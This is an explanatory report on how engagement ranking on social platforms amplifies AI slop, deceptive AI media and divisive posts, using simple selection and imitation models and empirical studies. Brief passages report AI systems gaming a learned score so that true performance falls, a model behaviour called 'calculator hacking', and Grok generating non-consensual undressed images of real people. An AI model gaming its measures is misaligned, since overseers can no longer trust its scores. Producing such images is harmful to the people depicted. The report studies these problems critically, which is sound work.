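# How Engagement Ranking Spreads the Worst Outputs of Generative AI

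## What is the feedback loop, and who takes part in it?

Generative AI models produce text, images, sound and video from a short written request called a prompt. Much of this material goes onto platforms such as YouTube, TikTok, Facebook and X, which host posts and rank them. A platform's ranking system is software that selects and orders the posts each user sees. It relies heavily on engagement, meaning measured reactions such as views, watch time, likes, comments and shares. Posts that draw strong reactions reach more people, their makers can earn money from the attention, and other makers copy them. The same system then ranks the copies, creating a feedback loop. Ranking therefore filters what the public sees of generative AI, and what gets through can be worse than what the models usually make. Critics call much of it "AI slop", a disputed term for low-effort, mass-produced AI content.

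### From prompt to imitation

*Defective, Amplified, Contested* (Li and Banks, 2026) describes a 60-second AI video with 186.5 million views. In it, a red-haired cat in ragged clothes, sick of poverty, throws a plate at the ginger cat she lives with. He works harder and saves for a ring, but she leaves him for a rich white cat with a luxury car. His fingers look human as he throws their framed photograph to the floor.

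Michigan Public's *'AI slop' videos may be annoying, but they're racking up views* (2025), a story by the American radio network NPR, describes how another maker of cat videos works. Mark Lawrence I Garilao, a 21-year-old computer science student in the Philippines, runs a YouTube channel about a kitten and its muscular father. He thinks up some dialogue, draws the characters with ChatGPT, animates them with a video model called KlingAI and edits the result. A clip takes him an hour or two, and he posts one or two a day.

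YouTube then offers the clip to viewers and records what they do. YouTube says its systems check whether people watch the video, ignore it or click "not interested", how long they watch, and whether they like it or rate it well in a survey. If viewers respond well, the ranking system shows the clip to more people, and this extra reach is called amplification. Most uploads get few views. Selection is the step in which a few of the many outputs receive most of the views.

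X has published more of the arithmetic than its rivals. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, explain the version that X released in 2023. For each visit the system gathered roughly 1,500 candidate posts, and a neural network estimated the probability that this user would like, repost or reply to each one, among other reactions. The system then added up the estimates, each multiplied by a weight:

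score = 13.5 × P(reply) + 1.0 × P(repost) + 0.5 × P(like) + …

Suppose a cat video has a 10% chance of a like from some user, a 2% chance of a repost and a 0.1% chance of a reply. Its score on these three terms is 0.0835. A news analysis with chances of 3%, 1% and 0.3% scores 0.0655 and ranks lower. If the analysis were provocative enough to raise its chance of a reply to 0.5%, it would score 0.0925 and rank above the cat video. The sum has no term for whether a post is true or well made, and a furious reply adds as much as a grateful one. However, the network also predicts negative feedback, and separate filters remove posts flagged as unsafe. X has since changed the weights, and the set it published in August 2026 cut the weight for replies to 5.0, but Li and Gao note that the score is still a weighted sum.

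Producers have noticed that hostile comments can help their posts. Garilao used to mind when commenters accused him of making slop, but now he gives them a heart emoji and thanks them for their engagement. On X in 2023, that habit would have helped his posts rank higher. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) cites weights from an early analysis of the code, under which one reply was worth 27 likes, or 150 if the post's author reacted to it.

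Video producers earn more when more people watch. Google, which owns YouTube, pays channel owners according to how many people watch their videos and see the advertisements. Ansheng, a Chinese producer who runs several cat-drama accounts, says in *China's AI-generated pet dramas take the internet by storm* that a video with more than 10 million views earns him 1,200 to 2,000 yuan ($170 to $280).

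In the imitation step, producers copy the topics, formats or prompts of outputs that did well. Garilao had his best month when he gave his kitten videos characters from "Italian brainrot", a popular set of AI-made figures that includes a shark in Nike shoes. Daily Dot found dozens of copycat accounts telling AI cat stories, many about the same fat ginger cat.

### What each party sees and controls

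The model provider, the producer, the platform, the audience and the advertiser all keep the loop going, though none of them sees all of it.

A model provider is a company or group that builds a generative model and offers it to others. OpenAI, for example, receives Garilao's request for a picture of a cat. OpenAI can refuse requests or limit how many each account makes. But Garilao animates the picture with another company's model and posts the video on YouTube, and OpenAI has no ordinary way of learning that two million people watched it.

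The producer may be a student with a hobby or a content farm, which is a person or business that publishes in volume to earn money from attention. Producers choose the prompts, the number of posts and which successes to repeat. They cannot see the ranking weights on most platforms, but they get plenty of feedback. YouTube tells creators that its Analytics pages show which formats their audience prefers and what other channels and content that audience watches. Any creator can use these pages to study an audience, and a content farm can also use them to choose what to produce next.

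Platforms have the most information and control in the loop because they hold the reaction data, set the ranking and write the rules on pay and removal. Outsiders can check little of this, even at X, which has published code for its feed. Bekavac and Mayer traced that code backwards from the finished feed and found 13 points where it depends on a model, service, list or setting that X did not release. The parts that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect.

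Viewers see only the feed, where they can like, dislike or scroll past what appears. YouTube says that "Not interested" and "Don't recommend channel" help its system learn what to avoid, but many of the Reddit users whom Li and Banks studied reported otherwise. Some said they had clicked "not interested" hundreds of times or erased a decade of viewing history, and the slop still came back. People use these forums to complain, so the posts can't show how often the controls fail. YouTube's description doesn't include a success rate either.

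Advertisers supply the money. X's system places advertisements between the ranked posts, and X lists "brand safety signals" among the data it attaches to posts. These signals let a platform keep advertisements away from material that would embarrass the advertiser. An advertiser can set such limits or take its budget elsewhere, but it rarely chooses which individual clips its money goes to. Tang and Wikström, media researchers at Queensland University of Technology, point out that users see advertisements for as long as they keep scrolling, whatever the content.

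Some companies fill two of these roles. Google has built its own video model, Veo 3, into YouTube Shorts, and X's ranking now uses a model based on Grok, the chatbot that also makes images for X's users.

### How the loop differs from misuse

A request for a clip of a sad ginger cat gives the provider no reason to refuse. Any harm comes later, when the ranking system favours one clip out of thousands and other producers make their own versions. This differs from the familiar picture of AI misuse, in which one user asks for something like a forged document or a scam letter, and the attempt fails if the model refuses. Even a model that rarely makes lurid clips will produce plenty of them if its users make enough clips. Two providers with equally good models could therefore end up with very different public reputations, depending on which outputs people see.

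Harm can also come from quantity. Nishal, Sax and Kieslich (2026), in *Why AI Slop Matters, but Not Like That*, argue that a flood of political slop could shift collective behaviour even if no single piece manipulates anyone. They offer this as a possibility, without measurements. Software development has a more mundane version of the problem. *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026), a study of how programmers discuss AI slop, observes that each AI-made contribution submitted without a quality check shifts work onto reviewers and maintainers. A steady stream of these small burdens can exhaust the volunteers on whom a project depends.

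Content farms and clickbait existed before generative AI. The main change is that the models make each post cheaper to produce. Tang and Wikström found hundreds of TikTok videos of animals doing the same "motorbike dance", all animated from one AI template, with some accounts posting dozens a day. When posts cost almost nothing to make, a producer can afford to let most of them fail.

### Three senses of "worst"

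People who say that the worst AI content rises to the top may mean content that is low in quality, false or deceptive, or harmful to people. In practice, content can have one of these problems without the others.

In one of Garilao's clips, the kitten asks to swim in a pool of slime, and the story ends with his father already stuck in it and calling for help. More than two million people have watched it. Adam Bumas of the newsletter Garbage Day told NPR that the video exists "purely to be engaged with", and by most standards it shows little craft. NPR's reporter found it funny. Viewers won't mistake a talking cat for news, and the clip shows no real person. If it does harm, it does so as one of many such videos, which Jason Koebler of the news site 404 Media argues divert attention from artists who work without AI.

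The video of a French coup is bad in another way, because it deceives people, and a more convincing forgery would deceive more of them. On December 9, 2025, a 17-year-old in Burkina Faso posted AI-generated footage in which journalists appeared to report that a colonel had seized power in France, though there had been no coup. It drew more than 12 million views on TikTok and Facebook, according to Arab News' *Burkinabe teen behind viral French 'coup' video has no regrets* (2025). Seneweb reported that the boy earned seven euros from it, and that besides making money he wanted to answer what he called lies about the countries of the Sahel. According to heise online's *Fake news about coup*, French officials asked Facebook to block the video, and the company replied that the video did not break its terms of use.

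A sexualised image of a real person made without their consent wrongs that person, even if the image is technically excellent and viewers know that a model made it. In January 2026, users and regulators in many countries protested that Grok was undressing people in their photographs on X without their consent, according to a news report on the LexisNexis site. The European Commission has since opened a formal investigation into risks from Grok's deployment in the EU. The request itself is harmful in these cases, so this is misuse in the familiar sense, and the provider could refuse it. The image harms the person shown even if only one viewer sees it, and ranking can increase that harm by showing it to more people.

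### The dispute over "slop"

The word "slop" blurs these differences. Merriam-Webster, which made it the 2025 Word of the Year, defines it by low quality, large quantity and the use of AI. Other definitions depend on whether anybody asked for the material. MINT Research's *AI Slop* finds this disagreement throughout the literature and considers it unresolved.

For *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025), Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues asked 19 experts in fields such as writing, linguistics and philosophy what makes a text slop. They grouped the answers into information utility (relevance and enough substance for the length), information quality (factual errors and bias) and style quality (repetition, incoherence and a wrong tone). Professional copy-editors then marked up news articles and short answers to search queries. They often highlighted the same passages but hardly agreed on whether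 a whole text was slop. On Cohen's kappa, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, pairs of editors scored between −0.12 and 0.11. Kappa runs low when a label is uncommon, but a measure that corrects for this reached only 0.21. Each of the seven specific faults the editors marked still made a verdict of "slop" more likely, so the label has some content even though people apply it differently. Three language models from 2025 did badly at the same task, calling 3% to 8% of texts slop when the editors called about 35% slop. Those models would have been poor automatic slop filters for a platform, at least for text.

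Li and Banks analysed 516 Reddit posts and comments in which ordinary users used the phrase "AI slop", and defined it as "audience-contested, AI-generated content characterized by constitutional defects and enabled by platform logics". Constitutional defects are faults in the content itself. Posters complained most about distorted images (108 mentions), then about cruelty and other immoral content (92) and nonsensical plots (63). Falsehood came up 39 times. The definition includes the platform because many posters were angrier about having the material pushed at them than about the material itself. Enjoyment appeared 68 times, even though the sample was built by searching for an insult. The sample would miss people who like these videos and never use the word.

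*Why Slop Matters* (Kommers, Duede and colleagues, 2026) argues that people's enjoyment of slop matters and objects to treating slop as mere pollution. It describes typical slop as superficially competent, far easier to make than it would be without AI, and suited to mass production. It argues that slop serves a social function by meeting demand for very specific content. People would happily watch a great deal of content that nobody makes because each audience is too small to cover the cost, and AI brings that cost close to zero. The paper also cites art that gained respect after being dismissed. In 1939 the critic Clement Greenberg dismissed Norman Rockwell and the songs of Tin Pan Alley as kitsch, but Rockwell now has a museum and the songs have become the "Great American Songbook".

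Nishal and colleagues reply directly to the original argument, which relied on the example of a child who would enjoy a video of their own father dancing in his underwear. They argue that this video is private and carries a definite joke, so it doesn't fit the original paper's own description of slop as mass-produced and empty of intent. The example also leaves out whether the father agreed. They consider the appeal to kitsch too broad, since critics' past mistakes would equally excuse spam. They also reject the idea that platforms simply meet an existing demand for slop, because platforms design their products to create a need for constant consumption.

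Part of this disagreement is about the word "function". Kommers and colleagues include a dictator's propaganda among the uses of slop, so they clearly do not mean that every function is good. The objection about demand is more fundamental, and neither paper provides data to settle it. The 186.5 million views are weak evidence of what people wanted, because people were watching what a ranking system had put in front of them. Garilao's nearly 600,000 subscribers are somewhat better evidence, since subscribing takes a deliberate click.

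Some people would rather drop the term "AI slop." Doug Belshaw's *The term "AI slop" is sloppy* argues that it lumps too many different things together and blames the technology for what incentives and people do. The cases above support the first objection. A rule against repetitive, mass-produced video might catch the kitten in the slime pool, but it could easily miss a single forged news report or a single image of a woman undressed without her consent.

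## How does ranking by engagement change which outputs people see?

Ranking by engagement can change the mix of AI outputs that people see even if the model stays the same. It can do this through selection, which redistributes views among a fixed supply of posts, and through imitation, which changes the supply. A platform can have strong selection and hardly any imitation, so it helps to estimate their effects separately.

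### Selection

Suppose that one type of output makes up a share s of everything posted, and that it gets r times as many views on average as the rest. Its share of all views is:

share of views = rs / (rs + 1 − s)

This is because, if every other output gets one view, the type in question collects rs views and the rest collect 1 − s. If r is 1, the type's share of views equals its share of production. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, gives the general form of this rule, in which a type's new frequency is its old frequency multiplied by its fitness and divided by the average fitness. Here fitness means views instead of offspring, its usual meaning in biology.

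The following example is an illustration with invented numbers. One output in 100 is bad, in a single fixed sense: low in quality, false or harmful. A bad output goes viral with probability 0.005, and any other output with probability 0.001. A viral post gets 1,000,000 views and every other post gets 100. A bad output therefore gets on average:

0.005 × 1,000,000 + 0.995 × 100 = 5,099.5 views

The same sum for any other output gives 1,099.9 views, so r is about 4.64. Bad outputs then get about 4.5% of views, although they are only 1% of what is produced. Nearly all of those views go to the 1 in 200 bad outputs that go viral.

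This result depends on bad outputs being more likely than others to go viral. If they weren't, they would get 1% of views on average, however many views viral posts got. Whether bad outputs actually get more engagement is a separate, empirical question. The result also depends on viral posts getting far more views than others. If a viral post got 10,000 views instead of a million, r would drop to 1.36 and bad outputs would get only 1.4% of views. If viral posts got more than a million views, r would rise, but it could never exceed 5, the ratio of the two probabilities.

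These figures are averages, and individual feeds can vary widely because the ranking depends on each user's reactions. With an average of 4.5%, many people could see almost no bad outputs while a few see little else.

### Luck

Viral posts are so rare that chance matters even in a large batch. In the example, 10,000 outputs include 100 bad ones and produce about ten viral posts. There is a 61% chance that none of the bad outputs goes viral, in which case together they get about 0.1% of views. If one of them does, together they get about 8.5%. Two platforms with the same model, users and ranking rules could therefore look quite different for a while.

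Luck has more influence on what becomes popular when people can see what others chose. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, invited 14,341 people to listen to 48 unknown songs and download any they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly assigned the others to eight separate "worlds", where they could also see how many times earlier participants in their world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in each world.

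Downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than among the people who chose independently. Which songs did well also varied between worlds, although every world had the same songs and the same kind of listener. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Both inequality and unpredictability were greater when the songs appeared in a single column with the most downloaded at the top than when they appeared in a grid in random order.

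The column is a simple form of ranking by engagement, so the experiment supports the idea that such ranking widens the gap between hits and failures. It can't show whether false or harmful items rise, because "quality" in this study meant popularity among people who chose independently. The experiment also had no personalised feed, and each person could take part only once. The researchers expected social influence to be far stronger in real markets, where marketing and media attention also affect people's choices.

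A later experiment with 12,207 participants, *Leading the Herd Astray*, reversed the popularity figures so that unpopular songs appeared to be hits. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. A producer who looks at a list of hits therefore can't easily tell which ones succeeded on merit, and may copy one that succeeded by chance.

### Imitation

Now suppose that every new output is a faithful copy of an existing one, and that outputs are copied in proportion to their views. The bad outputs' share of views in one round then becomes their share of production in the next. In the example, that share rises from 1% to 4.5%, then 17.8%, then 50.2% over three rounds.

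Bad outputs start at odds of 1 to 99, and each round multiplies the odds by 4.64. Three rounds multiply them by almost 100, to about 1 to 1. By then bad outputs take 82% of views.

Full copying is an extreme assumption, since many people post their own ideas and pay no attention to what is popular. Suppose instead that only a fifth of new production copies, while the rest keeps the original 1% rate of bad outputs:

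next share of production = 0.2 × share of views + 0.8 × 0.01

Bad outputs now settle at about 4% of production and 17% of views. The table shows where they settle at other rates of copying, with everything else unchanged.

| Part of new production that copies | Bad outputs, share of production | Bad outputs, share of views |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 4.5% |
| A tenth | 1.6% | 7% |
| A fifth | 4.1% | 17% |
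| Half | 37% | 73% |
| All | 100% | 100% |

The jump between a fifth and a half comes from a threshold at about 22% of production copying. While bad outputs are rare, copying multiplies their number each round by roughly r times the fraction of production that copies. At a fifth, this factor is 0.93, so bad outputs would dwindle without a fresh supply. Above the threshold, the factor is greater than 1 and bad outputs can spread by copying alone.

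The threshold affects how much a safer model can help. Suppose the provider cuts the rate of bad outputs in fresh production from 1% to 0.1%. If copies make up a fifth of production, bad outputs settle at 0.8% of production instead of 4.1%. If copies make up half of production and copiers can still get the model to make bad outputs, these reach 36% instead of 37%, and the safer model mainly delays the rise.

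### Separating selection from copying

The Price equation, named after George Price, splits any change in a population into a part due to selection and a part due to changes in copying. In words, the average changes because some members leave more copies than others, and because copies differ from their originals. In symbols:

w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here z is 1 for a bad output and 0 for any other, so the average z̄ is the bad outputs' share of production, and Δz̄ is the change in that share from one round to the next. The number of copies that an output inspires is w, with average w̄. The covariance Cov(w, z) is positive if bad outputs inspire more copies on average than others. Δz is the difference in z between an output and its copies, and E(w Δz) is the average of this difference, weighted by each output's number of copies.

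In the first round of full copying, dividing by w̄ gives a selection term of 3.5 percentage points, and the copying term is zero because the copies are faithful. If a tenth of the copies of bad outputs were harmless, the copying term would be −0.45 points. If producers exaggerated as they copied, so that 2% of the copies of ordinary outputs were bad, that alone would add 1.9 points. Such a small bias can matter this much because ordinary outputs are so numerous.

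The equation also covers fresh production, since Frank allows descendants that don't resemble their ancestors at all. When a fifth of production is copying and bad outputs are at their steady level, selection adds 2.5 points each round and fresh production subtracts the same amount. *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011), from the same series as Frank's article, describes this kind of balance between selection and what it calls transmission.

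A worsening feed therefore does not prove that ranking made it worse. In *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, Nettle (2020) makes the same point about songs by simulating 1,000 singers over 20 generations, with each singer learning from five predecessors. In one simulation, singers with simpler songs attract more learners, so songs become simpler by selection. In another, learners choose their teachers at random but forget details, so songs become simpler through copying alone. In a third, singers with complex songs attract more learners, but the learners forget so much that songs still become simpler. The curves showing the decline in complexity look almost identical in all three simulations.

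On a platform, lurid videos might likewise spread because viewers prefer them or because producers exaggerate whatever they copy. Changing the ranking would do more to limit the spread if viewers' preference is the cause. To tell the two causes apart, a researcher would need to know which outputs inspired which copies and how many views each one got.

Critics of the Price equation call it a tautology, and Frank and Nettle both accept that it is one, in the sense that it rewrites a change that has already happened. It cannot predict the next round, when viewers may react differently. *Cultural multilevel selection of institutions for sustainable social metabolism* (2026), which uses the equation to study cultural change, also notes that cultural fitness has numerous conflicting definitions. The three-round example avoids this problem by assuming that videos with more views are copied more.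 In practice, a video might attract millions of viewers but few imitators because it is hard to reproduce.

### When selection improves content

Selection improves the feed if good outputs engage people more. If the two probabilities in the example were swapped, bad outputs would go viral with probability 0.001 and others with probability 0.005. Bad outputs would then get 0.2% of views, and three rounds of full copying would reduce their share of production to about one in 10,000.

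In one experiment, selection by listeners improved computer-made music. Imperial College London's *On the origin of music by means of natural selection* (2012) describes DarwinTunes, a program that started with loops of random sound and kept a population of 100, each eight seconds long. Listeners rated 20 loops at a time on a scale from "I can't stand it!" to "I love it!". The program paired the ten best, mixed their musical elements and replaced all 20 loops with the offspring. In a separate test, listeners consistently preferred loops from later generations, without knowing which generation each loop came from.

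According to the study's abstract, published with *Data from: Evolution of music by public choice* (2012), 6,931 people rated music loops over 2,513 generations. The music improved quickly and then stalled. Using the Price equation, the researchers attributed the stall mostly to less faithful copying.

In DarwinTunes, people directly rated how much they liked each loop, so the measure was close to the goal. Watch time and replies are less direct evidence of what people value. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, describes the danger of ranking by such measures: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

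In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) express the relation between a measure M and a goal G as M = G + ξ. On a platform, M would be engagement, G the real value of an output, and ξ everything else that attracts reactions, such as outrage or a misleading cover image. They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing the measure further stops helping the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal.

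Which form applies depends largely on how often ξ takes extreme values. If G and ξ are independent and normally distributed, the measure loses its usefulness very slowly, and choosing the highest scores still works well. If ξ has a much thicker tail, so that enormous values are fairly common, M and G can become negatively correlated among the top scorers. El-Mhamdi and Hoang calculate that in such cases, even with a correlation of 0.9 between measure and goal, picking fewer than the top 49% of candidates could be counterproductive. Safely picking the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. In the illustration above, the selection is much narrower, since about one post in 1,000 goes viral.

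Value and the other causes of engagement may also be related. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, allow for this and add a "benign" outcome, in which the measure becomes less informative but harder selection still yields better results. They prove that this happens with normal distributions if G varies more than ξ. The average value of the selected outputs then rises in proportion to:

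(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

Here a is the variance of G, b is the variance of ξ, and c is their covariance. The numerator, a + c, is the covariance between value and engagement, so its sign matters in the same way as the sign of the selection term in the Price equation. It can be negative if ξ varies more than G and is highest where G is low, as it would be if the least valuable posts provoked the strongest reactions. Selecting more strongly for engagement would then make the feed worse.

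Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a case of the strong form, in which ξ has a thick tail and its largest values tend to occur where G is smallest. As the selection threshold rises, the average value of what passes falls towards the minimum. These are mathematical results, and neither paper tests which case describes a real platform.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton found a similar reversal in AI training experiments in 2023, as *The Veto Variable* (2026) recounts. As they optimised an AI system harder against a learned score, the score kept rising, but true performance peaked and then fell. They measured "true" performance with another model that stood in for human judgement.

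Producers can weaken a measure further by designing posts to score well on it. *After One-Click Video* (2026) considers platforms that show each new video to a small trial audience before promoting it. A trial can measure the appeal of the cover and the first three seconds, and producers can optimise both. In the paper's toy model, new content grows threefold and all the added mass-produced videos barely pass the trial. Good content then makes up about 7% of the top pool. This can happen even if viewers don't prefer bad videos, because the trial doesn't separate them from good ones.

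### Saturation

The three-round example assumes that bad outputs keep their advantage however common they become. But audiences may tire of a format, which would lower r as the format spreads. Suppose r falls linearly from 4.64, when bad outputs are rare, to 1, when they make up half of production. Under full copying, their share then rises from 1% to 4.4%, 16.6%, 40.6% and 53.5% over four rounds, drops to 46.2% in the fifth, and eventually settles at half. Fatigue hardly slows the first two rounds because few people have seen enough of the format to be bored by it.

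In *An attention economy model of co-evolution between content quality and audience selectivity*, Chujyo, Okada and colleagues (2026) model an audience that becomes choosier as poor content spreads. Producers make either high-effort or low-effort items and earn the same per view for both. Viewers either spend time and effort searching for high-effort items or watch a random selection. Both groups gradually shift to whichever option has worked better for them.

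High-effort content always disappears in this model if:

m σ (1 − σ) × (extra benefit of a high-effort item) < cost of searching

Here m is the number of producers, each of whom makes one item, and σ is the fraction of items that a viewer has time to watch. One of the paper's examples has 20 producers and viewers who can watch half the items, so m σ (1 − σ) is 5. With an extra benefit of 1 and a search cost of 10, low-effort content takes over completely. With an extra benefit of 3 and a search cost of 2, high-effort and low-effort content can coexist. The equilibrium formula then gives 93% high-effort producers, even though fewer than 4% of viewers search. The system can still collapse from a bad enough starting point.

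When the two kinds coexist, a rise in low-effort content makes more viewers search, which rewards effort again, and the swings shrink over time. Payment per view does not appear in the inequality, so paying producers more per view would not prevent this kind of collapse. The model has no ranking system, and Chujyo and colleagues did not fit it to platform data, so it shows how saturation could work but does not estimate how quickly real audiences get bored.

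Viewers also tire of particular formats more than of bad content in general. If they get bored of cat melodramas, producers can switch to another kind of low-quality video. A false news story does not need to resemble the previous one. Boredom could therefore limit each format while the total share of bad outputs kept rising.

### Why tests of typical requests miss the effect

If a model provider tested the model in the example on 1,000 typical requests, it would find about ten bad outputs and correctly report a rate of 1%. The test would not show that bad outputs get 4.5% of views, because it counts each output once, no matter how many people see it.

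Small tests can also miss rare outputs altogether. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) notes that evaluations typically use hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) calculates that an output with a one-in-a-million chance per query would appear about once a day at a million queries a day. If it is the kind of output that people share, it may need to appear only once to spread.

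More realistic tests give better estimates of how often a model misbehaves. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI's Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took representative conversations with an earlier model and had a new model write the next reply. For kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by at least half, the method correctly predicted the direction of change 84% of the time. On disallowed content, where the researchers could compare it with a standard set of difficult prompts, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the prompts. It still made large errors. For GPT-5.4, it predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 of a behaviour called calculator hacking, but the actual figure was 35.2.

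Even a perfect version of this test would measure how often outputs occur, not how far they spread. It also relies on past conversations, but imitation changes what people ask for next. In the chat data that Williams and colleagues studied, changes in users' requests caused less error than differences between the test environment and the real one. But those were private ChatGPT conversations, where users don't choose their next request from a public list of popular outputs.

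El-Mhamdi and Hoang identify the same weakness in testing recommendation systems on fixed datasets. In a simple simulation, they let recommendations change a user's preferences, and this feedback was enough to produce the strong form of Goodhart's law. A fixed dataset cannot reveal such a problem because it does not contain the simulated user's later preferences. In *AI Social Responsibility as Reachability*, Basir (2026) describes how individually defensible steps can together lead to a feed dominated by polarising content, but this is an informal illustration without data.

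A provider could correct for selection by weighting each test output by the number of views it would probably get. In the example, that means counting a bad output 4.64 times as heavily as any other, which raises the measured share of bad outputs from 1% to 4.5%. The platform has the data to estimate that weight, but the provider usually does not. The provider would also have to repeat the test as producers copied new hits and changed their prompts.

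## Does engagement favour worse outputs in practice?

The example in the previous section assumed that a bad output is five times as likely as any other to go viral. None of the studies below measures this ratio across everything a model produces, but several compare AI-made posts with other posts, or ranked feeds with unranked ones. They provide modest evidence that engagement favours deceptive AI images and videos, and stronger evidence that it favours angry political posts, whether or not AI made them. They are mostly inconclusive on whether it favours low-quality outputs.

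### Low quality

The largest study, *AI Writing on Social Media Is Associated with Greater Engagement and Productivity* (Wu, Ng and colleagues, 2026), analysed 995,629 public LinkedIn posts by 420,288 authors, published between June 2025 and February 2026. It excluded posts of fewer than 50 words because they contain too little text for AI detection. The detector EditLens scored each post from 0 to 1 according to how heavily AI seemed to have written or edited it. The study measured engagement as the number of comments plus the number of reactions, such as likes.

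Famous authors get more reactions whatever they write, so the main analysis compared posts by the same author. It covered 559,149 posts by the 106,968 authors who had at least two. A post that scored 0.1 higher than another by the same author got 1.5% more engagement on average, and 1.9% more comments. The median post had 76 reactions and comments, so 1.5% is about one extra reaction or comment. A difference of 0.1 is fairly big, since recent posts scored only 0.114 higher on average than posts from before ChatGPT.

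For each 0.1 increase in score, posts were also 3.0% longer, 11.9% less likely to contain a link, and more likely to ask readers to comment (by 3.1%), share (1.6%) or follow (5.0%). One post promised a money-making secret to anyone who commented "TRUST". Asking for comments seems to work, since posts that did so got roughly 60% more of them than the same author's other posts.

Wu and colleagues estimated each feature's contribution to the association between AI score and engagement by multiplying how much the feature changed with the AI score by how strongly it was associated with engagement. For length, this gives 0.291 × 0.31, or about 0.09. The full association was 0.152 on the same scale, so length accounted for 59.9% of it. The absence of links accounted for another 34.0%, while the three kinds of request and closing questions together accounted for 4.8%. All ten features examined accounted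 for 92.4%, and the remainder was too small to distinguish from zero. Most of the advantage was therefore associated with long posts without links, which people can also write by hand.

The researchers also followed 44,936 authors over time. Those whose average AI score rose by at least 0.1 gained 5.6% in engagement per post, while those whose score fell by at least that much lost 6.4%. Authors whose scores barely changed gained 1.9%. The loss persisted when they changed which authors they included, but the gain was less reliable. When they added authors with only two or three posts, the advantage of rising scores over unchanged ones shrank to 0.9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

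All of this evidence is observational. An author who badly wants a post to succeed may use AI and also spend longer on it, and the extra care could explain the extra reactions. The study also doesn't measure quality, and posts that used more AI weren't necessarily worse, since AI may have turned clumsy drafts into clear ones. In an experiment described in *Generative AI outperforms humans in social media engagement*, consumers preferred posts written by the model GPT-4 to posts written by people. Of the LinkedIn features, requests for engagement come closest to a recognised fault, because many platforms treat them as spam and demote them, but they explained less than a twentieth of the association.

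### False or deceptive content

X's Community Notes system lets users write corrections to posts they consider misleading. A note becomes public only if people with differing viewpoints rate it helpful. Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs (2025), in *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, collected 82,076 posts that had received such notes between January 2023 and January 2025. They used a language model to identify the notes that called the content AI-generated, which gave them 6,024 AI-made posts.

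The AI-made posts got 40% more impressions, 17% more reposts and 48% more likes than the other flagged posts. But they contained more images and videos, and were roughly twice as likely to be about entertainment. After adjusting for these and other differences, including how many followers the author had, the researchers found that the AI-made posts got 12% more impressions, 16% more reposts and 19% more likes.

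The sample contains only posts that people flagged as misleading. The results therefore suggest that AI-made falsehoods do better than older kinds, such as a real photograph with a false caption, but they can't show whether false AI outputs do better than accurate or harmless ones.

Across the whole sample, posts that a language model rated as having low believability got more likes and impressions than those it rated medium or high. It gave the low rating to 77% of the AI-made posts and 62% of the others. Many viewers may have enjoyed a fake as a joke or a spectacle, in which case a false picture could spread widely but deceive few people.

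In *The Synthetic Media Shift*, Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026) extended this work to January 2026 with more than 150,000 pairs of notes and posts, including notes that had not been approved. They sorted the posts into AI-generated media, edited media and real media with misleading captions. They counted a post as viral if its combined reposts, likes and replies put it in the top 1% for that month. They divided each type's share of viral posts by its share of all the posts, so a ratio of 1 means that type went viral as often as average.

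| Type of misleading post | Images | Videos |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | 1.56 | 1.25 |
| Edited | 1.02 | 1.13 |
| Real, with a misleading caption | 0.91 | 0.97 |

A flagged AI image had about a 1.56% chance of going viral instead of 1%. Compared with the other two types combined, AI images were roughly 1.75 times as likely to go viral and AI videos roughly 1.3 times. Both ratios are well below the ratio of five in the invented example, and both again compare AI-made falsehoods with other falsehoods.

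AI-made posts succeeded mainly through likes, while posts with misleading captions drew relatively more reposts and replies. X's 2023 weights favoured replies over likes, so the ranking system may have helped AI images less than their totals suggest. AI videos typically got their first note after 11.3 hours, compared with 9.1 hours for videos with misleading captions, and the extra time uncorrected may also have helped them spread.

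The two studies agree, but both use data from the same platform's note system. If note writers overlook certain kinds of AI content, that content will be missing from both studies.

### Harmful content

Drolsbach and colleagues had their language model estimate how much damage each flagged post could do if people believed it. It rated 38% of the AI-made posts as low in harm, compared with 28% of the others, and about 5% of each group as high. Posts rated medium or high got fewer likes and impressions than low-harm posts, but more reposts. A ranking system that gave enough weight to reposts could therefore favour the posts rated more harmful, while one that relied on likes would not. The study didn't track whether the posts hurt anyone.

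An audit of Twitter, as X was then called, gives better evidence about what ranking itself does. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, recruited 806 American users in February 2023, before AI content was common. A browser extension recorded the first ten tweets the ranking system would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order. Because each person judged both sets, differences between users can't explain the results.

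The ranked tweets expressed more anger than tweets in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations (measured across the chronological tweets). Among political tweets alone, the difference was 0.75. The ranked tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 in each case. After reading them, people felt somewhat worse about those opponents.

The researchers also asked whether participants wanted to see tweets like each one. Overall, people wanted the ranked tweets slightly more than the newest ones, by 0.06, but they wanted the ranked political tweets less, by 0.18. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with ranking switched on. For political tweets, this is a real platform's example of the gap between measure and goal that Goodhart's law describes.

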